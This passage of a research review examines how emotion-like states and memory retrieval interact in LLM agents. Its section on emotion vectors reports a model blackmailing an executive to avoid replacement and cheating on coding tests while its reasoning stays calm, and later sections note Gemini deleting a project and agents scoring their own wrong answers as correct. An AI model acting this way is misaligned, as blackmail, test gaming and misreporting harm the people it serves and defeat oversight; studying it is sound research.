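A bereavement at (−0.6, −0.8) and a celebration at (0.6, 0.8) both have an intensity of 1. Kim's retrieval score is 50 times the semantic similarity plus a measure of the memory's strength, and the emotional ratings help emotional events rank higher. This could make the robot recall dramatic events too often, but it doesn't favor sad events over happy ones.

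Emotion can also affect recall without having its own term in the retrieval formula. *ZifaMem* (2026), a memory system for AI companions, scores a memory as 0.35 times its semantic similarity, plus 0.30 times its strength, plus 0.35 times its importance. Stored emotion contributes to a memory's strength, and an emotional peak can turn a session's summary into a lasting memory.

In *PsychoAgent*, each significant event produces a factual record and an emotional interpretation with a salience (emotional importance) between 0 and 1. For each decision, the system retrieves the ten most relevant factual records. It also finds the 30 most relevant emotional memories, then keeps the ten with the highest salience. Checking relevance first should keep out intense memories unrelated to the situation, but each store in the experiment held only 36 emotional memories, so the relevance check removed just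 six.

The experiment used three scenarios. Sara, a teacher, finds an overdue electricity bill that her partner Bob dismisses. Emily, a software engineer, watches a colleague win approval for her idea. Maya learns that a friend has shared something she said in confidence. For each scenario, the researchers marked ten emotional memories in advance as critical to the conflict. The main control used the same memory stores and retrieved the same number of memories, but chose the emotional ones by similarity alone.

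The full system retrieved 93% of the critical memories, a simpler version that searched one combined store retrieved 67%, and the control retrieved 50%. The full system did best in all three scenarios, but three scenarios are too few to compare any two versions reliably.

The result is also weaker evidence about the ranking rule than it first seems. In Sara's store, the ten critical memories are also the ten with the highest salience, from 0.82 to 0.98, and no other memory is above 0.78, so ranking by salience was almost certain to find them. The memory in eleventh place is that Sara becomes tense when someone says a problem is "not a big deal", which is what Bob has just said about the bill.

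Retrieving different memories had no clear effect on behaviour. Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. They gave the full system slightly higher ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.12$). The researchers suggest that each prompt described the conflict so clearly that any version could respond sensibly. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether recalling different memories changes behaviour.

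### Three days of rising stress

*PsychoAgent* also has a lasting emotional state, a list of numbers from 0 to 10 for feelings such as stress and sadness:

$$p_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,10]}(p_t + 0.1\,g)$$

Here $g$ is a change that the language model proposes based on the situation, the agent's action and any changes to its memories. The clip function keeps each number between 0 and 10. The retrieval rule doesn't use the state $p$, so with the same store and query, Sara would retrieve the same memories whether she was calm or distressed. The state can still affect memory indirectly, because the model that reads it also creates memories and revises their salience.

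These parts interacted in a story about Sara, Bob and their daughter Mary that covered three simulated days. At the end of each day, the system combined recent events and strong emotional memories into a dream-like text and stored it for the next day. Sara's stress rose from 3.0 to about 8.1, and her sadness also increased.

This looks more like a spiral than any other published result from these systems. But it comes from a single illustrative run with no control, and because the story is about a family quarrel, a language model might well make Sara more stressed as the quarrel continued, even without a memory store. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the system's effect from the narrative's. It would be useful to rerun the story with neutral memories in place of the ones Sara retrieved, which their logs should make possible.

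After the third day, the characters were prompted to reflect. The average salience of Sara's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while Bob's barely changed. At least in this run, one round of reflection weakened the ranking advantage of Sara's worst memories.

The researchers warn about "rumination-like repetition". They recommend showing where each memory came from, limiting how often the system can retrieve it, and letting its salience decay if nothing supports the memory. If salience stays the same, similar questions will keep returning the same few memories, whatever the agent's mood.

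### A bias towards bad memories

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe a version of *Generative Agents* with a negativity bias. They call it NEVER, for "Negative Emotional Valence Enhances Recapitulation". It adds a fourth term to the original retrieval score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{relevance} + \text{importance} + V$$

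$V$ is the strength of the memory's valence, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the valence is negative. In the first section's example, the failed migration scored 2.65 and the smooth one 1.33. If their valences are −0.8 and 0.8, the new term adds 1.2 to the first score and 0.8 to the second, which widens the gap from 1.32 to 1.72.

The agent's mood isn't in this score either, so a cheerful agent has the same bias as a gloomy one. In the toy model from the previous section, suppose the agent is twice as likely to recall any given negative memory as any given positive one, half the tone of each new memory comes from the agent's state, and half its tasks go well. Then about 64% of its memories end up negative and its state settles near −0.56, whether it starts out happy or sad. A strong enough mood-matching rule would instead keep happy agents happy and sad agents sad, so researchers could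 distinguish the two rules by starting agents in opposite moods.

The textbook's experiment takes place in a simulated café. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with the same personality, but only Dolores has the negativity bias. Their manager, Bernard, is moody and sometimes confrontational. According to the chapter, Dolores's negative memories also get higher importance ratings when she stores them. Because importance triggers reflection in this design, she would reflect more often after bad experiences and store more conclusions about them.

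This is a student exercise. The chapter says that the bias can cause measurable shifts in behaviour, but it gives no scores, number of runs or running time, and nobody seems to have published results from it elsewhere. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that small changes to a personality description can greatly alter an agent's behaviour, and they ask students to consider the limits of having one language model judge another's output. The two baristas may also talk to each other, so the control could pick up some of Dolores's gloom. The names are another complication because all three match characters in *Westworld*, a television series about androids that recover painful memories. A careful version would need many runs, with the names and roles swapped.

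### Moods that last

The characters in Sentipolis have a mood made up of three numbers from −1 to 1: pleasure, arousal and dominance (how much in control the character feels). It changes after each exchange in a conversation and again when the character reflects on recent events. It also fades with time:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+\Delta t) = \mathbf{s}(t)\,2^{-\Delta t/120}$$

With time measured in minutes, the mood halves every two hours, so it loses about 11% of its strength in each 20-minute simulated step. A low mood could keep deepening only if the conversations and reflections it led to added back more than that at each step.

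A language model turns the numbers into a short description of the character's feelings, which is added to the prompts for conversation and reflection. The character also stores its emotion with each new memory. The character's emotional state can therefore affect its behaviour, which creates memories, and reflection on those memories changes the state.

The remaining link, from a character's state to what it recalls, is less clear. Fu and colleagues suggest that emotional tags make retrieval favour emotionally important encounters, creating "positive feedback loops" that help groups of friends form. But in their implementation details, they describe retrieving memories by semantic similarity, with no term for mood or emotion. A character's mood might still influence the questions it asks during reflection, much as the timid database agent searches for what could go wrong, but they report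 no measurement of this.

A memory's text can be a poor indicator of the mood behind it. In one logged conversation, Tom, a shopkeeper, and John, a pharmacist, exchange rumours about Sam Moore, whom Tom dislikes. Tom's pleasure rises from 0.22 to 0.72, while John's falls from 0.22 to −0.07. A program that rated only the text might classify the memory as negative for both of them.

Six hours later, Tom's pleasure is 0.79. It would have faded to 0.09 if nothing else had happened, so later events must have kept it up. A memory loop could do that, but Tom and John had also spent the day talking and secured a delivery deal, which is reason enough for Tom to be pleased.

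The simulation covered 12 hours in the lives of 25 characters, and language models judged the results. With GPT-5.2, characters with a lasting mood scored an average of 6.6 out of 10 for emotional continuity, compared with 2.3 for the original *Generative Agents* design. Their believability was 35% to 85% higher, depending on the judge. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, believability was 7% to 26% lower, perhaps because the model exaggerated the emotions in its prompt.

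Fu and colleagues also ran a test with another model, Kimi-K2, in which moods no longer faded back to neutral by themselves. This was the best opportunity to see a mood spiral, but they report only the judges' scores, so we don't know whether any character's mood did. Believability fell by about 1.2 points and emotional continuity hardly changed. (The published table explains its plus and minus signs inconsistently, so these figures follow the researchers' discussion.) In another test, they removed mood from both memory and prompts. Continuity fell by 1.7 points, but because both changed at once, we can't tell how much of that was due to memory.

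### Helplessness without a memory loop

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, gave agents brief emotions, lasting moods and fixed personalities, and simulated a classic experiment on learned helplessness. In that experiment, people who had been unable to stop a noise later failed to stop one that they could have stopped. In the group that showed helplessness, people failed in 50% of trials, ordinary generative agents in 5% and agents with lasting moods in 55%. (The published table seems to have swapped the labels of two groups.) When the researchers reduced the agents' control further, the failure rate rose to 60.6%.

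Dong and colleagues attribute the helplessness to accumulated negative emotion. But another version, which they describe as having a module for thinking about oneself instead of the mood system, failed in 61% of trials. An agent that comes to see itself as powerless may give up regardless of its mood. The design also doesn't isolate the role of retrieved memories, because the agents had actually experienced a noise they couldn't stop.

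Their mood equation can also produce a spiral without any influence from memory. If recent emotions are similar to the current mood but weaker, the equation pushes the mood further from them, making it more extreme. Suppose a character's pleasure is −0.6, its recent emotions average −0.3, and each update increases the difference by 10%. The first update lowers its pleasure to −0.63. If the emotions stay at that average, pleasure reaches the minimum of −1 on the ninth update. Moods in this system also fade, which works against the effect, but when such an agent spirals, it makes sense to check the mood equation before attributing the spiral to memory.

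*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) tests a more direct link from recall to state. The researchers saved an emotional pattern from a small model's activations and added it back when the model recalled the event. This made the model's threat ratings more sensitive, but its behaviour changed only when it also had the relevant knowledge. The researchers created this link themselves, and they tested only single recalls, so the restored emotion could not influence which memory came next.

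### How much of the loop each system closed

In this table, a closed loop means that an agent's state could influence its later memories and that those memories could influence its state.

| System | Loop closed? | Length of test | Spiral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | Personality questionnaires | Not tested |
| Xie and colleagues | No | Single questions | Not tested |
| *PsychoAgent*, three scenarios | No | Single decisions | Not tested |
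| *PsychoAgent*, family story | Yes, but without mood-matched retrieval | Three simulated days | Stress rose, with no control |
| van Duijn and colleagues | Possible by design, with a fixed negativity bias | Not reported | No published results |
| Fu and colleagues | Yes, but without mood-matched retrieval | 12 simulated hours | None reported |
| Dong and colleagues | Between feeling and action; memory's role unclear | 18 trials in the helplessness test | Helplessness, but no evidence of a memory loop |

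A developer could build the missing combination from existing parts by replacing the question's emotion in Huang and colleagues' formula with the lasting mood from Sentipolis, and having the agent search its own stored notes. Researchers could then switch off the fading of moods, run copies of the agent with and without the emotional term, and record each copy's mood at every step.

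## Emotion-like states and state-dependent recall in ordinary models

Most agents have no mood variable and no emotional term in their retrieval formula, but their state can still affect recall through the search text, as it did when the timid database agent searched for what could go wrong. The model writes that text after reading the rest of its context, including its persona, its plan and the tone of the last few messages.

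### How a query carries the state

Suppose the database agent searches by similarity alone. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example: how much a text concerns migrations, trouble and success. The failed migration is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the smooth one is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a note about a mail server crash is (0, 1, 0). A neutral query is (1, 0, 0), a timid one (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a confident one (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine similarities are:

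| Memory | "Customer migration" | "What went wrong in past migrations?" | "How to complete a migration" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer migration failed | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Supplier migration went smoothly | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mail server crashed | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If the system returns two records, the timidly worded query retrieves two accounts of trouble. One has nothing to do with migrations, and it displaces the record of the success that the agent could have copied. The agent then writes its next query with both accounts in its context.

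The state may also lead the agent to recall memories that don't match it. A worried agent might search for a migration that went well so that it can repeat the steps, much as some people recall happy memories when they are sad. And if the software uses the user's exact words as the memory query, the model's state can't affect that query.

The experiment for estimating $\beta$ in the toy model would measure this route directly. The result would depend on whether the state changes the query's wording and whether the embedding captures tone as well as topic. Research on how models represent emotions provides indirect evidence on both.

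### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model, averaged its activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one "emotion vector" per word.

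These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol for pain and asked for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before the model's reply.

Steering with the vectors also changed the model's behavior. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical activation size, raised the rate to 72%, while adding the "calm" vector at the same strength reduced it to zero. In seven coding tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about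 70% of the time when they added it.

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so a single scale from bad to good would not capture the effect. In one coding example, a model steered toward desperation cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. An agent that logged such a run might store a calm note about a passed test, and anyone who checked its memory for gloomy language would find nothing wrong.

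Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions influence people. These experiments don't settle whether the model feels anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no pattern that continuously tracked the assistant's mood, which may be their most important finding for memory. The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words, so when Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. The researchers also trained a separate detector to find a character's underlying emotion even when the character was talking about something else. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but its strongest responses to ordinary documents had little to do with emotion.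 The researchers suggest that if the model tracks a lasting emotional state, it may do so by looking back at earlier text when needed.

This makes the text in the context especially important. In one experiment, a user wrote that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both cases. The model's later layers still represented the difference throughout the description of the party, and the difference was very pronounced just before the reply. A gloomy note retrieved at the start of a task could similarly affect how an agent processes what follows.

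The activity of the vectors just before a reply also predicted their activity during the reply ($r = 0.87$). Their activity at the end of the user's message predicted it less well ($r = 0.59$), so the model was not only copying the user's mood. Of these results, this one is closest to the query route, since a search query is also text that the model writes. But the test used only the first 20 tokens of replies to eight prompts, and a user's message is more likely than a database search to elicit emotional text.

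The main axis along which Claude's emotion vectors differ runs from unpleasant to pleasant and agrees well with human ratings ($r = 0.81$). *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a similar axis in a version of Google's Gemma without assistant training ($r = 0.72$). Some of that structure is already present in the fixed list of numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before it processes any context ($r = 0.48$). Sofroniew and colleagues expect a simple embedding model to show much the same structure. If it does, the embedding of a gloomily worded query should be somewhat closer to those of gloomy records even when the topic is the same, though the topic could still matter far more.

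Another result suggests that agents may not tend to ruminate. When Claude chose between pairs of activities, it tended to prefer those that activated positive emotion vectors, and steering with the "blissful" vector while it read an option made that option more attractive. If the same preference applied when an agent chose which memory files to open, the agent would favour pleasant ones. The options in the experiment were tasks, such as formatting data into tables, so applying the result to memory files is a guess.

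### Asking a steered model to remember

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) adapted psychologists' tests of mood-congruent memory for language models. They steered four models towards emotions such as joy, anger and sadness, using prompts, extra training or vectors added to the activations. They then made requests such as "Recall a past situation that made you feel something strongly."

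Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B generated a memory of volunteering at an animal shelter. Steered towards joy, it generated a memory of its wedding day. Steering towards anger produced a memory of a boss shouting at it in front of customers, and steering towards sadness produced one of losing its grandmother. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each answer, and the label matched the intended emotion in 87% of answers with the best prompts and about 75% with vectors added to two middle layers. These figures cover descriptions of current feelings and responses to ambiguous situations as well as memories.

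Llama has no personal past, so it invented its stories about weddings and grandmothers to fit the emotion. Invented memories are weaker evidence of state-dependent recall than memories retrieved from a store. An agent with three recorded failures can retrieve at most three, however low its state, but a model can invent any number. With a store, researchers can also see a bias when a sad agent retrieves a failure although an equally relevant success was available. An invented memory has no such alternative to compare it with. Finally, the judge labels the emotion of the telling, so a mournful account of a happy wedding could count as a sad memory.

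Another problem is that the prompts told the model to "pretend that you are a human experiencing" the emotion, so a sad story may show only that the model follows instructions, as did the students who acted out a mood in Eich and Macaulay's experiment. Steering with vectors avoids the explicit instruction, but it can change the tone of everything the model writes, whether or not the text involves memory.

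A second task comes closer to real retrieval. The model had to select ten words from a long list that included "cheery", "kitten", "isolation" and "mausoleum". The request didn't mention mood. The list stayed visible, so the task tested choice more than memory, but an agent that picks memory files from a list of names is also choosing among visible options.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues combined this task with another, in which the model filled in missing letters (so that "h_ll" could become "hill" or "hell"). They measured how far the words were from the intended emotion, so lower scores were better. A plain instruction to feel the emotion scored 0.59, the same instruction with five example sentences scored 0.50, and vectors scored 0.57. The published tables give no score for the unsteered model, so it's hard to tell how much any of these methods changed the choice of words. The example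 sentences were full of emotional language, which might have suggested some of the words directly.

When a plain instruction changed from "very little" to "very intense" emotion, the share of open-ended answers with the intended emotion rose from 60% to 80%, but the word score improved only from 0.60 to 0.58. Prompts that make a model sound much sadder may therefore have little extra effect on what it selects. If the same is true of retrieval, the tone of an agent's messages would be a poor measure of its recall bias.

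### Adding the emotion back at recall

The experiment in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* concerns the opposite link, from memory to state. The system saved an emotional pattern from a late layer of Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and a second pattern from an early layer to represent what the scene was about. When a new scene resembled the old one, the system recalled the old scene and restored its emotional pattern.

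In the decision test, the model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had been hurt, and a safe red one. Without intervention, it usually chose the blue path.

| What the model received | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| No memory | 20% |
| Emotional pattern | 22% |
| Text description | 52% |
| Both | 80% |

With 40 answers in each condition, the difference between the last two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. But the emotional pattern had to be four times as strong as in the study's story-writing test, and at that strength about half the responses turned into unrelated stories.

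The story-writing test is more relevant to ordinary agents, which store text rather than activations. The model continued a story set on a dark residential street, with or without memories of being robbed and bitten by a dog in a warehouse district. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, rated how threatening each continuation was from 1 to 10, without knowing which memories the model had been given. The average was 3.5 with no memory, 4.9 with the emotional pattern alone, 6.6 with a text description alone and 7.3 with both, so a written record was enough to make the model portray an unfamiliar street as much more threatening.

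But the effect depended on the setting. In a sunny marketplace that resembled the model's pleasant memories, a text description lowered the threat rating from 2.5 to 1.2. The memories made the model better at telling the two kinds of place apart rather than generally fearful.

Only similarity between scenes triggered recall, so a frightened model would be no more likely than a calm one to retrieve a frightening memory, however long the system ran.

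### Spirals within one conversation

A model without a memory store can also appear to spiral. In 2025, press reports described Google's Gemini deleting an entire project after what looked like a crisis of self-worth. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tried to reproduce this kind of behaviour in nine models. They gave each model a task, such as an unsolvable number puzzle, and kept telling it that its answer was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10.

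Gemma 3 27B reacted most strongly. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, which the researchers counted as high. Some of its replies turned into capital letters and rows of emoticons. Gemini 2.5 Flash became harshly self-critical but stayed coherent. Outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% of eight-turn conversations reached a high score.

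The whole conversation stays in the context here, so no retrieval step selects the gloomy parts. The model's own distressed replies might still make the next one worse, but a rising score doesn't show that they do. Each turn also adds another rejection, and the model could be reacting only to the number of rejections.

Soligo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the model's own words. They cut off very distressed replies 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. None of the models recovered consistently, but this may be partly because language models are good at continuing text in the same style.

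Dhoot and Shah (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, ran a better test of the link. They rewrote the model's replies in the first six turns to sound more frustrated, then measured the complete replies that followed. Gemma 3 stayed highly frustrated. In Gemma 4, the next generation, frustration dropped sharply and no longer carried forward, although on maths puzzles it remained somewhat above its usual level. In the toy model's terms, the influence of past text on the present state, $\kappa$, seems much lower in Gemma 4. Alternatively, Gemma 4 may have recognised that it wouldn't have written the altered replies. Repeating the test with artificially calm replies would help distinguish these explanations.

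Training probably accounts for much of the difference between models. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. From the same neutral openings, 2% of raw Gemma's continuations expressed high distress, compared with 6% for its assistant version and none for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo. The raw models were broadly similar, so Gemma's later training seems to have amplified the tendency.

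The problem was also easy to reduce. Reassuring the model in every message roughly halved its average distress in three-turn conversations, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or more. Training Gemma to prefer calm replies over distressed ones worked far better. Just 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles cut high-distress replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles. The researchers found signs that training reduced the emotion inside the model as well as in its text.

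Yet when they had the retrained model continue from near the end of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5. This resembles the toy agent with two stable states, where the outcome depends on the starting state. But they measured only a single continuation each time, with no further turns, so a model that was recovering slowly would have looked much like one that was stuck.

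*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers a possible explanation for Gemma's instability. In a small pilot, emotional prompts immediately activated a group of Gemma's internal features that the researchers associate with immersive role-play, while neutral prompts left it in its assistant role even after ten turns. Llama moved into this role-play mode more gradually. The researchers suggest that the mode may amplify Gemma's distress, but they haven't shown that it causes the distress. Dhoot and Shah's results fit this idea, since Gemma 4 stayed closer to its normal assistant pattern than Gemma 3 did.

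Newer models still show some distress-like behaviour. Gemma 4's frustration rises with repeated rejection, though far less than Gemma 3's. Dhoot and Shah mention that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable 5 reports bursts of frustration, and Soligo and colleagues note that Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. These reports don't show how often such outbursts happen or whether they build on one another to form a spiral.

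Dhoot and Shah also compared models' reasoning with their replies to the user. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. In Gemma 4, the replies became more frustrated while the reasoning stayed analytical, although the margins of error were wide. An agent built on Gemma 4 could therefore carry more frustration into its next session by saving its replies than by saving its reasoning.

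## How an agent's own output becomes its later memory

An agent may retrieve a reply it saved earlier, copy it in a similar task and then save the new result as well. A single mistake, or one day of timid replies, could spread through its memory this way. Researchers have tested this mostly with errors, not moods, so their experiments show how past behaviour carries forward but not whether a mood does.

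### Copying the nearest example

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when an agent's current task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the output in that record. They call this experience-following. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four records per task.

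The researchers plotted running averages of the similarity between the current and retrieved tasks and the similarity between their outputs. In all three agents, output similarity rose with task similarity. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because both averages can rise simply as the store fills up. Similar tasks also often have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory might show some of the same pattern. For AgentDriver, the researchers say they compared each planned path with the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

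A further experiment with AgentDriver is more convincing because the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in its saved paths had been causing new errors, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. The gap between using its own paths and using the correct ones widened over time if the agent saved everything or if a language model decided what to save. It closed if the agent saved only paths close to the correct one.

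The choice of what to save made a large difference to two of the three agents:

| What the agent saved | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. They improved with a good filter, because an agent copies good work as well as bad. But the results in the last row depend on using correct answers in place of a careful human checker, and a working agent usually won't have those answers.

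The effect of deleting old records also depended on the checker. The researchers removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. When they judged those results against the correct answers, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the judge's mistakes caused useful records to be deleted.

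A checker can also reliably test for the wrong property. If the database agent saves every migration that loses no data, it will save Tuesday's overly cautious attempt and may copy it next time.

### When a deleted rule comes back

Agents often save general rules as well as records of what they did. If someone deletes a rule, such as Monday's advice to take more care, the agent can infer it again from the log of a job it did while following the rule. The new version may be worded so differently that a search for the old one wouldn't find it.

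Wang and colleagues break this error reproduction into three probabilities:

$$P = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent draws a new rule from records of runs in which it had a faulty rule in its context, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is also faulty, and $\eta$ is the chance that the agent stores it. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the agent would store such a faulty rule 18% of the time. This 18% isn't a growth rate, because the agent might have written some of those rules even without seeing the earlier faulty one, and might later delete them.

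The researchers looked for this pattern in their agents' logs. They flagged a stored rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged "parent" were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could cause both parent and child to be flagged, and the researchers don't report the group sizes or a way to judge the uncertainty.

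To test error reproduction directly, researchers could delete a faulty rule from two copies of an agent and compare how often it returned in each. Both copies would have the same logs, except that one would lack the runs the rule had influenced. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, so error reproduction remains a plausible mechanism with only correlational support.

### Records, rules or both

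The main experiment compared four memory designs. One kept full records of past attempts and their outcomes, one kept only rules and summaries drawn from those records, and one kept both. The fourth, Anti-Persistence, kept the records but wrote new guidance for each task and discarded it afterward.

The agents worked on three text-based benchmarks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They used three models, which made nine settings, and ran each setting three times. These are the final success rates, with an ordinary agent without memory for comparison:

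| Memory | Average of all nine settings | Llama, chores | Llama, science | Gemma, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 29.3% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Full records | 53.5% | 41.6% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules only | 49.0% | 42.7% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% | 33.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9% | 54.7% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

Stored rules alone beat having no memory in all nine settings, although full records did better in seven. On the science tasks, combining rules with full records gave Gemma its best result of any design but gave Llama its worst, below its result without memory. With both, Llama averaged 1.15 model calls per science task, compared with 5.25 with full records alone. It may have been giving up almost immediately, but this could not be confirmed.

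The contrast was even sharper with ExpeL, an earlier system that saves lessons from experience. It raised Qwen's success rate on household chores from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama's from 29.3% to 7.2%. Stored lessons can therefore help one model and harm another.

A smaller test isolated the effect of the rules' content. Qwen attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps and succeeded in 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. Incorrect rules and no rules differed by only about one task. The rules stayed fixed throughout, so the test couldn't show whether errors lead to more errors.

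### Guidance that lasts for one task

Before each task, an agent with Anti-Persistence chooses one of four ways to use its records. It can read them as they are, extract useful actions from past successes, draw up a plan from those successes, or list mistakes to avoid from past failures. To choose, it usually looks up as many as ten attempts at similar tasks and gives each approach $\mu$ a score:

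$$U_\mu = \hat r_\mu + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The average reward $\hat r_\mu$ gives more weight to similar and recent attempts and includes a small penalty for extra model calls. $N$ is the number of attempts the agent looked up, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the approach. The square-root term favours approaches the agent has tried less often.

In the researchers' worked example, an agent has to heat an egg. Listing mistakes has averaged a reward of 0.65 over two of ten attempts, so it scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. Extracting actions has averaged 0.10 over four attempts and scores only 0.48. The agent therefore lists its mistakes and writes a warning not to heat food it isn't holding. After the task, it saves the record of what happened and discards the warning.

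Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings and used the fewest model calls on average. That comparison can't isolate the effect of discarding the guidance, because the method for choosing an approach was also new. The researchers also tested a version that stored the guidance for later tasks, and it did worse than discarding in all four settings they tried. On chores, storing the guidance lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its level with no memory, but lowered Qwen's only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

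Discarding guidance doesn't erase the log of what the agent did while following it, so the agent can still repeat past errors. But it would have to draw the faulty lesson again each time, from records that might by then include some successes.

### Agents that mark their own work

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* uses the term "Echo Gap" for a problem with self-graded memory. An agent gives some of its wrong answers high scores, and the most overrated answers then influence its later work the most. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

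If an agent ranks its memories by score, it is more likely to retrieve those with high scores. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* models this by giving each memory a chance of retrieval proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its stored score and a smaller $T$ favors high scores more strongly. Suppose a store holds 80 right answers with a score of 1 and 20 wrong ones with a score of 0. If $T$ is 0.5, wrong answers make up 3.3% of retrievals. If the agent mistakenly gives eight of the wrong answers a score of 1, their total share rises to 10.7%.

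An agent that retrieves by similarity alone will find the same memories whatever their scores, but if it can see the scores, it may trust an overrated memory more. The researchers studied such an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent saw four similar past attempts and whether it had judged each one correct. It failed 32% of the time when none of the four was a wrong answer marked as correct, and 61% of the time when all four were.

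They used these figures to model the loop. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong and $e$ the agent's error rate:

$$e = 0.32 + 0.38\,p, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}$$

The agent marked 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct, which gives the second equation. Starting from a clean store, the wrong fraction $p$ rises to 0.28, then 0.39, then 0.43, and settles at 0.45. Near that point, each pass shrinks a small change in $p$ to about 38% of its size, so the loop gain is well below one. The real agent's store ended up 42% wrong, and the researchers take the close match with the predicted 45% as evidence that errors had compounded beyond the 28% expected without a loop.

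The match is less impressive than it seems. The same agent with no memory failed on 47.6% of the questions. If it had marked its answers in the same way, about 43% of those it trusted would have been wrong, even without a loop. The 28% figure assumes that the agent would normally fail only 32% of the time, but that rate comes from questions whose neighbours it had mostly answered correctly or at least hadn't overrated. Those questions were probably easier. The researchers found the same trend within each of three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still vary a great deal in difficulty.

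Changing the scores gives better evidence that they matter. Another version of the agent marked down memories whose queries had crashed, returned nothing useful or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. Its accuracy averaged 56.9%, compared with 54.0% for the self-graded version and 52.4% without memory. Inflated scores therefore lowered the agent's accuracy somewhat, although using memory with inflated scores was still slightly better than using none.

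On the factual questions, the correlation between stored scores and the truth was 0.22. Corrections from GPT-5.4, a stronger model, raised it only to 0.32, because GPT-5.4 tended to be wrong about the same answers. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

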